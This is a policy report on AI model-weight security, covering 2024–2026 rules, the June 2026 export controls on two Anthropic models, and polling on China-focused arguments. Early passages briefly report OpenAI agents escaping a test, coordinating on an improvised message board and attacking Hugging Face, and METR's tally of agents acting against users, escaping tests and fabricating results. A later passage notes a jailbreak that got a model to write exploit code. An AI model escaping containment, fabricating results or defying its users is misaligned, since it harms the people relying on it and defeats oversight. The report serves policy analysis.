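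METR praised OpenAI for its openness and said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR also admitted that trying not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgment calls. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. They pointed out that an OpenAI team had already seen agents using an improvised message board in late May.

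Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in a comment published with OpenAI's first account of the attack that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and that the answer was broad access to AI for every defender. His company's business depends on open models, so he would probably say this anyway. But the attack gives his view some support, because Hugging Face's staff were already using their own open-source models to reconstruct it before OpenAI contacted them.

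Developers can secure model weights and still let outsiders investigate incidents. METR's team analyzed more than 1,000 transcripts without taking the models away. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigator can also question a model on the developer's own servers, where the cap on outgoing data still applies. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by leading companies' agents, including acting against users' wishes, escaping from tests and fabricating results.

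Protecting research methods restricts scrutiny more than protecting weights does. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. A model's reasoning may reveal how its developer trained it, but it is also some of the best evidence of why the model misbehaved. Advocates who ask for secrecy around methods as well as weights should expect to lose some of that evidence.

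Secrecy also affects who holds power. If only a few executives and officials with security clearances can see the most capable models, few people can object when one of them misuses a model. Barnett and Scher assess a secretive American government project to build advanced AI first. They judge the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors to be low, because few people would have the models. But they judge the risk that the world gets stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship to be high, and they list an authoritarian power grab among the ways the project could fail. Both ratings follow from a small group controlling access.

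An isolated data center concentrates power whatever the reason for building it, so leaving China out of the argument does not remove this danger. But an advocate who cites the threat from insiders has already conceded that executives and officials need watching, and can naturally go on to ask for outside auditors who can see the records and legal protection for employees who report abuses. A campaign concerned only with foreign thieves might instead treat an employee who talks to outsiders as a leak. Balesni and colleagues mention that a full safety case might need checks on weight security and whistleblower protections.

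## Which weight-security rules were enacted in 2024 and 2025, and on what grounds

Lawmakers and officials in the European Union, the US federal government, California and New York wrote rules on weight security in 2024 and 2025. Some were concerned about foreign spies, while others wanted to prevent theft by anyone, and the Europeans also worried that a model might copy itself to outside systems. None of the surviving rules requires every frontier developer to reach a fixed security level on RAND's scale.

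### Two earlier attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government who held the weights and how the company protected them. The order set no minimum standard of protection. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to put security in place before they began training a large model, with protections appropriate to the risk from "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled hackers who stay inside a network for a long time, usually on behalf of a state. The bill did not name any country. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people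 used them. No American legislature has since enacted such a demanding security requirement for frontier developers in general.

### The European Union's duty and its code

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and it covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

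The Act does not define "adequate". Its preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft among the dangers, and suggests securing the weights as one protection against them. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice with more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

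Each company that signs the code must set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects. A March 2025 draft had called for at least SL3, RAND's level for defending against crime syndicates and insiders. The final version drops RAND's label but keeps roughly the same attackers as its minimum. It also counts the model as a possible insider and calls for safeguards against self-exfiltration.

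The code exempts any model that is less capable than an open one. A company with a closed model may therefore drop these protections once an open model overtakes it, which fits Rescorla's point that guarding closed models provides only a limited delay. European officials justified demanding protection against criminals, employees and runaway models without mentioning China, but they let each company decide how seriously to take the threat from foreign states.

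### Biden's last measures against foreign rivals

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, on the grounds that foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI and use it for their own purposes. He made rivals' operations against American AI companies a top priority for the intelligence agencies, and told officials to warn developers promptly about hackers and spies. The agencies also had to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors were most likely to attack.

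All of these instructions went to federal officials, so a developer that received a warning could ignore it. When Trump revoked the executive order, he left the memorandum in place. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on its annual intelligence bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), still treated the memorandum as a standard for how spy agencies use AI.

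The Commerce Department went further in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule. The rule, best known for sorting countries into tiers for the purchase of AI chips, also put export controls on model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most of the world. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could have avoided much of the licensing by meeting certain conditions. The department left out open models because anyone can already download them.

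The rule could help secure model weights by controlling where companies stored their models and by requiring security measures at foreign data centers. Its licensing requirement could not stop theft, since thieves are unlikely to apply for an export license. Officials justified the rule largely by what rival states might do with advanced AI, such as developing weapons or mounting cyberattacks.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration wanted to beat China at AI as much as its predecessor had, but it objected that the rule, which was written with China in mind, burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries in the lower tiers.

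### California and New York

California's second attempt succeeded when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

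California's law lets developers choose how much security to promise, though they must make the promise public. A developer that promised only to stop amateurs would comply if it kept its word. Developers must report stolen or altered weights to the state only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so officials might never learn that Chinese spies had copied a model and were secretly using it.

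New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required protections against "sophisticated actors" and made the theft or "escape" of model weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's rule on weights mentions China. Both legislatures were mainly concerned with catastrophes such as biological attacks and AI that its developers cannot control.

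### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

The main attempt in Congress to secure AI models came from lawmakers concerned about China. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act on June 11, 2025. His co-sponsors were John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the intelligence subcommittee that LaHood chaired.

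*Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, gives the four's reasons. LaHood said the Chinese Communist Party was "aggressively targeting" American AI, and Moolenaar said the United States had to win the AI race. Their main evidence was that DeepSeek had apparently used illegal distillation to learn from American models. LaHood was blunter in Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, where he said that China had "a plan to replace the United States" and that it cheated and stole.

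The bill's text, available in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), doesn't name China. The bill directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend American networks, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting AI that would pose a grave danger to national security if stolen. The possible thieves included "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors", which could have covered a rich criminal organization.

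The NSA would have had to identify weak points at AI data centers and developers, and the models, parts and research insights that would help a thief most. It would then have proposed ways to detect and stop attacks. It would also have had to determine which security levels, if any, needed substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government facility, including weight protection, staff vetting and security clearances. The first progress report would have been due after 90 days and the final one after 270.

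These tasks were poorly suited to the sponsors' favorite example, distillation, which a secure government facility does not prevent. The bill counted the "exploitation of public interfaces" as a form of theft, so the NSA could have covered distillation in the playbook, but most of the playbook concerned theft by intruders or insiders. The bill also stated that its provision on government involvement did not authorize any regulation. Even if Congress had passed it unchanged, the bill would not have required any company to improve its security.

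### From a playbook to guidance

The House Intelligence Committee copied the playbook provision almost word for word into section 411 of its annual intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee doubled the time for the first report to 180 days, gave the NSA a year for the final one, and told it to consult other departments where appropriate. The Senate's July version did not include the playbook. It asked the NSA's AI Security Center to set up a facility where the government and AI companies could do security research together.

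In November 2025, Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced their own version of the Readiness Act. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, published by Kelly's office, they warned of "foreign adversaries" but did not mention China. Kelly said the bill would defend American AI from "anyone trying to exploit it", and that the idea came from his own plan for safe, transparent and accountable AI.

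The text of the senators' bill, in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), asked for "guidance" rather than a playbook and dropped the study of a government project. It was more practical in other ways, as it would have required the guidance to include procedures to protect weights and ways to reduce insider threats. It also added sabotage to the list of dangers. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reported that the NSA would also have to visit AI companies' facilities and interview experts.

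Neither bill became law on its own. Negotiators put a much shorter provision, section 6601, into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025. The official text, published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), requires the NSA to develop guidance to defend AI from theft "by nation-state adversaries". Its instructions closely follow the structure of the Senate bill, but negotiators cut most of the details.

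Section 6601 does not mention weights or insiders. It sets no deadline, requires no progress reports, and does not require the NSA to consult AI developers. The NSA must publish the guidance, but may do so in classified form for readers it chooses. Both versions of the Readiness Act covered non-state attackers with enough resources, but Section 6601 covers only hostile states. The NSA could still include advice on insiders and weights, since a foreign state might bribe an employee to steal them, but Congress no longer requires it.

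The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* does not explain these cuts. The negotiators may have wanted to spare the NSA work, avoid any hint of regulation, or save space in a long bill.

The NSA also produces guidance anyway. Fox News noted that the agency's AI Security Center had released advice on protecting AI data in May 2025, before LaHood introduced his bill. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning about distillation rather than weight theft.

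Almost a year after section 6601 became law, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged the federal government to take responsibility for frontier developers' security instead of leaving it as a private business decision.

### The contract rule in the same law

A stronger provision of the defense act, Section 1513, attracted less attention. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts.

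According to the full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, tampering and theft, and it applies to both model weights and the methods used to develop a model. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's category for computers that handle intelligence and military secrets. Congress did not use RAND's scale, but this standard is closer to SL4 or SL5 than anything in the California or New York laws.

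If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model that it offers to the public, a thief who copies the weights from the company's commercial servers also has the military's model. Protecting only the Pentagon's copy would therefore achieve little, and the department could reasonably insist that the company protect every copy. But Congress also told the department to tailor its requirements narrowly to what each contractor develops, stores or hosts, and a reluctant company could cite that instruction to object. A developer with no defense contracts has no such duty.

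Congress also required the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. The act sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the procurement rules. It required only a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Kraus thought AI security was one area where the Pentagon and Congress appeared to agree, although the department had also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slowed AI down.

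AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) describes a rule for the Defense Department itself, which had 180 days to put a security policy for all military AI into effect. The policy had to address tampering and "model extraction", which means copying a model by querying it.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Neutral" means that the rule covers thieves in general without singling out foreign ones.

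| Provision | What it requires, and of whom | Does it bind developers? | Threat named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (2024) | Providers of the largest models must protect them adequately | Yes, with fines | Neutral | In force |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories must choose a security goal and meet it | No, but it helps them show compliance | Neutral; includes insiders and the model itself | In use |
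| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | Federal agencies must study threats and warn developers | No | Foreign states | Survived the January 2025 revocations; still a reference for senators that July |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Companies need a license to export the weights of the largest closed models | Yes | Rival states | Abandoned in May 2025 before compliance was due |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers must publish their weight-security practices and follow them | Yes, but they choose the practices | Neutral; internal or external parties | In force |
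| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers have duties close to California's | Yes | Neutral | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Defense act, section 1512 (2025) | The Defense Department must adopt an AI security policy | No, it binds the department | Neutral | In force |
| Defense act, section 1513 (2025) | The Defense Department must set security rules for its AI contractors | Yes, once the rules are in contracts | Neutral; "cyber threat actors" | In force, but depends on new procurement rules |
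| Defense act, section 6601 (2025) | The NSA must write guidance on AI theft | No | "Nation-state adversaries" | In force |

### Do binding rules avoid naming an enemy?

Of the five provisions in the table that impose duties on developers, four name no foreign state. Three provisions do name foreign states, but two of them only tell officials to study the problem or offer advice. The third, the diffusion rule, would have bound companies.

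Each body wrote the kind of rule it usually writes, in its usual language, so neutral wording is not what made some of the rules binding. The European Union and the American states regulate companies but have little to do with catching spies, so they wrote general duties for businesses. The NSA knows a great deal about foreign hackers but does not regulate AI companies, so Congress could hardly have expected more than advice from it.

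The defense act allows a fairer comparison, because the same Congress passed sections 1513 and 6601 on the same day. Section 1513, which is worded neutrally, will bind companies, while section 6601, which is about hostile states, will not. The Pentagon's power to set conditions on what it buys explains this difference better than the wording does. Congress also wrote binding rules in the same act that named Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek and an order to remove DeepSeek's app from intelligence systems. These measures keep Chinese AI out of the government rather than keeping American AI away from China, but they show that Congress can name an adversary in a binding rule.

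Neutral wording also doesn't mean that the drafters had neutral reasons. Section 1513 ties the strength of a contractor's defenses to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of a theft, so legislators could have voted for it whether they were thinking only about China or were worried about criminals. The Readiness Act is a clearer example, because its House sponsors repeatedly talked about China while proposing a text that covered any well-resourced thief.

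Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, which was neutral toward foreign rivals, and then dropped the diffusion rule, which was explicitly hostile to one. Both came from the executive branch, so a new president could discard them without Congress. Advocates who want rules to last therefore have more reason to care whether a legislature passes them than whom the rules name as the thief.

Most of the neutral rules let companies decide how well to defend against state attackers, which is a weakness for anyone worried about China. Section 1513 calls for more, on national security grounds.

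### What advocates can take credit for

Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the Readiness Act, but the endorsement does not show that the group changed anyone's vote. The sponsors did not mention it or any other advocacy group when they announced the bill. LaHood cited his committee's findings about DeepSeek, and he had already introduced another bill against China, on AI chips, in May. He says that China plans to replace the United States, so he probably did not need a safety group to warn him that it might steal a model. This evidence suggests that the advocates agreed with him rather than persuaded him.

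The wording of the House bill is better evidence of outside influence. Its drafters told the NSA to study companies' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", terms OpenAI and Anthropic use for their safety policies. They listed autonomy and self-improvement among AI's dangerous abilities, alongside biological weapons. They also told the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect AI models from states. They did not name the center, but RAND runs several such centers and had published *Securing AI Model Weights* a year earlier.

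Whoever wrote those passages knew the research on AI safety, and could have been an advocate, a RAND researcher answering questions, or a well-read member of the committee's staff. The hawks seem to have supplied the motive, and safety researchers many of the ideas. Safety advocates may have won those passages by talking about China, but hardly any of the ideas reached section 6601, because the negotiators removed the research center, the list of dangerous abilities and the study of a government project before the bill became law.

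Politico reported in December 2023 that people at RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder. The order, which lasted less than 15 months, included a reporting requirement for model weights that resembled what safety researchers wanted and did not depend on China.

Advocates have their strongest claim in California, where outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or helped write it. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. But the groups did not get all they wanted. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger of the two bills, and asked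 a panel of academics for advice, and SB 53's author drew on the panel's report.

In Europe, people from the AI safety field helped write the code itself. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. Those experts could include self-exfiltration without first persuading a legislator that it mattered. But companies and governments commented on every draft, and the explicit reference to SL3 was dropped.

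Nobody has published comparable evidence for section 1513, the most demanding American provision still in force. Neither Kraus, who used to work for an AI safety advocacy group, nor the Congressional Research Service credits an outside organization with it. Advocates may have worked on it privately, as lobbyists often do, but that possibility is not enough to credit them with it.

Safety advocates' best-documented successes therefore came in places where Chinese theft was not their main argument. This is only weak evidence against using the argument in Washington, because California state legislators don't make foreign policy and may not care what China steals. To show that the argument worked in Congress, an advocate would need more specific evidence, such as a staff member's account of changing a draft after a meeting, or a legislator who opposed the security rules until China came up.

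## How the US government used security powers over AI models in 2026

The rules of 2024 and 2025 mostly left frontier developers to decide how well to protect their models. In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further and put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from customers everywhere. Advocates who call AI a national security matter are inviting the government to use its security powers, but the events of June showed that they have little control over how the government uses those powers.

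### A voluntary order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the rest of the order doesn't require developers to guard their weights. Most of it concerns hacking, including how to defend government computers and how to find and fix software flaws.

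The order gave officials 60 days to set up a process for the most capable models. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

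All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Its only provision on guarding frontier models requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the government's own access to them. Because the tests are classified, the public cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible, and developers learn only what officials choose to share.

### Eighteen days in June

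On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

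Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

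American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa used Fable to plan her shifts, each answer could count as an export to France under the letter's reasoning. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

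Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that the order raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. A legal technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23.

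Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos, and that the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. He did not mention Fable, the version with more safeguards, so it stayed blocked for longer. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

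On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Customers regained access to Fable on July 1, and according to Fortune (2026), the market was back where it had been before the government intervened.

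### What China had to do with it

Lutnick acted after a report of a jailbreak, and nobody accused China of stealing either model. He gave as his legal reason the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. The firm called it unprecedented to base a worldwide rule covering every foreigner on that risk.

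The rule was a poor fit for the danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy, and the letter's text restricted only the spy. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable to get that code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it said government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

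Like the diffusion rule, the license requirement did nothing to stop theft. It could have made Anthropic's own work harder by shutting out foreign employees, though it did not apply to foreign-born citizens or lawful permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstated the effect when they warned in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a ban would exclude most engineers at American AI companies. They based the warning on the share of technical staff born abroad, which was up to 70% at the leading companies.

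Commerce's legal authority was also uncertain. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Commerce might answer that customers could copy the model's abilities through distillation, and Anthropic had often warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were doing this. A company's warnings about Chinese copying could therefore help the government justify restricting that company's customers.

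By contrast, giving an employee direct access to weights probably does count as releasing technology, according to the essay. Advocates who want the government to secure weights can therefore expect export law to be one of its easier tools, but that law restricts engineers' access based on nationality rather than on how much they can copy.

Anthropic had also asked for the US government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Instead, it received a private letter backed by criminal penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other department had needed to review the decision, according to S&P Global (2026).

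Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration, which had put it on a security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government had singled the company out. The limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, but the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution, whereas it sent OpenAI a request.

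### Two bills on frontier models

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before House committees. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a plan that covers protecting nonpublic weights from unauthorized changes or transfer. California's law has much the same requirement, but the bill would go further on weight security. A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

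The bill would require developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in California's law. It doesn't mention any foreign state. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping control.

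The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. This process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could argue that the limits did not apply to a similar letter. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

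Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills mentions no requirement to secure model weights. If "full access" meant handing over a copy of the weights, the government would have to protect that copy too.

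In 2025, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office promoted the NSA playbook bill, which put no duty on companies, as a defense against foreign adversaries. In June 2026, his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) said that Trump's voluntary order "lacks real teeth" and named cyber risks and new bioweapons as the dangers. He bases his proposal for mandatory reviews on those dangers. China appears in a companion bill, which would keep Chinese open models off federal systems. Gottheimer is only one legislator, and models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, so the change in the threat he emphasized may not explain why he demanded more.

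### Leicht's argument that controls accumulate

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that June was an early stage of a longer process. In his account, officials start with a sweeping measure and retreat when people object, but usually keep part of it. Each measure responds to a real danger, such as misuse, distillation or theft, so people who worry about that danger welcome it. Over time, companies end up needing permission to host models, release them or send weights abroad.

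On his account, the process needs no law at first. Companies cooperate because they fear something worse, and partly because their own models frighten them. Once the government sees each model before anyone else, officials can delay it without formally blocking it. If the NSA has not finished its tests when the 30 days run out, the developer can legally go ahead. But most would probably wait, because Kessler has told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

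Secrecy strengthens the agencies' position, because if the evidence about a model is classified, only people with security clearances can dispute what the agencies conclude from it. Leicht reports that the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models. He also thinks government control of AI could last longer than control of earlier technologies, because the government could use the best models and its hold over chips to find and slow anyone catching up.

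The way the June controls ended supports him. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. But some measures do disappear. Trump's officials dropped the AI diffusion rule, including its controls on weights, without keeping a smaller version, and opponents of the June order helped shorten its review period. A few months is too short a time to show that controls on AI only ever grow.

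Leicht thinks the dangers are real, so he does not argue for fighting security measures directly. He wants power spread among more institutions, with civilian agencies involved as well as intelligence agencies. He also wants independent evaluators who know more than the NSA and stronger protection for whistleblowers. He supports passing the FRONTIER Act soon because Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates after a shock. An advocate of weight security could follow this advice by asking for a law that names a civilian regulator and lets developers appeal, instead of asking officials to treat AI as a security emergency.

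### Would the agencies have stepped in anyway?

Advocates can reply that security officials would have become interested in AI in 2026 regardless of what anyone had said about Chinese theft. Leicht largely agrees. He expects officials to act when events alarm them, and cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became involved because small banks feared hackers.

The other proposals of 2026 support this reply, because a legislator could back any of them without believing that China was stealing weights. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new rules on containing models after the same attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment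 language to FRONTIER Act*). By September, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. One of them, Ted Cruz, spoke of biological and nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Rivalry with China still influenced which tool the government used. Commerce had regularly sent broadly similar private letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so it had practice in acting against a single firm. Some safety advocates had supported the chip controls, but they bear little responsibility for the June letter, because Congress passed the underlying law in 2018 and Commerce would have had the power without their support.

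The same alarm can lead to very different measures. Lutnick responded to a jailbreak with a rule about nationality, while Obernolte and Trahan proposed time limits and hearings for dangers that included hacking. Leicht thinks many people who care about AI safety would have felt much worse if an ill-equipped intelligence agency, rather than METR and Redwood Research, had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

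## What polls and message tests show about the China argument

Advocates who lead with Chinese theft usually expect it to persuade people when other warnings don't. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and China many times since 2024, and large majorities support protecting AI models from foreign theft. It is much less clear that naming China increases that support. Members of Congress, whom advocates most want to persuade, may also react differently from voters.

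### Polls, experiments and dial tests

A poll measures how many people agree with a proposal as the pollster worded it. It can't show that the wording persuaded them, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered a different wording.

A randomized wording experiment can show whether mentioning China changes support for securing models. Researchers randomly split respondents into groups and change one thing in what each group reads. Half might read that companies should protect their models from China, and the other half that companies should protect them from thieves. If support differs by more than chance would explain, the word "China" made the difference. But researchers usually measure opinions a minute after respondents read the sentence, without showing them an opposing argument.

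In a dial test, a small group listens to a script, and each person turns a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. A moderator may then ask them why. This is a good way to find the sentence that listeners dislike, but the groups are too small to show how many voters would agree with the script.

### What voters say about theft

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, has repeatedly asked about theft in its polls. It polled 1,481 voters on June 1–5, 2024, with a margin of error of 5 points. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% supported a law requiring the companies that build the most powerful models to use state-of-the-art security against theft by "hostile actors", while 4% opposed it.

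Later that month the institute polled 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, and this time it asked about China. TIME reported, without giving figures, that a majority worried about China stealing the most powerful American models and a majority wanted stricter security at AI companies. It also reported that 63% wanted to outlaw exports of powerful models to potential adversaries like China, while 14% were against it.

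The AI Policy Institute has since asked about mandatory security three more times, twice in *AIPI Toplines* (2025) and once in *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Date and sample | Thief named | Objection included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, 1,481 voters | "Hostile actors" | None reported | 80% | 4% |
| January 2025, 1,228 respondents | "Foreign adversaries" | None | 68% | 9% |
| January 2025, same poll | "Foreign adversaries like China" | Burdens companies and deters innovation | 64% | 15% |
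| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Foreign governments" | Costs money and slows development | 70% | 14% |

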